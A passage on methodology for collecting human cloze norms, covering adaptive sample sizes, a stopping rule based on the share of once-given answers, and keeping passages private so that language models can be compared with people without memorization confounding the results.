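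Open contexts need more answers than tight ones, so collecting the same number for every context wastes effort. Estimating the true distribution to within an average distance of 0.1 takes about 25 answers for the toast sentence and 140 for a context with ten equally likely words. With 500 contexts of each kind, collecting 140 answers for every context takes 140,000 responses, while adjusting the number to the context takes 82,500. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues recommend collecting answers until the entropy is stable, but it can stabilize while the estimate is still too low. It would be safer to continue until few answers occur only once, because the share of such answers estimates the probability of words that nobody has given yet. Some contexts would not meet this standard with a practical number of answers, and the norms should mark them as too open to measure. Because a context can meet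 the standard by chance, any simulation of the noise floor should use the same stopping rule.

New norms should also let participants continue a sentence instead of requiring them to end it, so that people and models face the same choice after "calling it a". The passages should be recent and unpublished, and researchers should keep the answers and the original next words private. Testing a commercial model means sending the passages to its developer, so researchers would need to hold some back for later models.

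Private passages would also let researchers compare the log loss of the pooled human answers with that of a model that has not memorized the text. If the model did better than people only on names and technical terms, researchers would know that they could use the norms for other words to judge a model's uncertainty.
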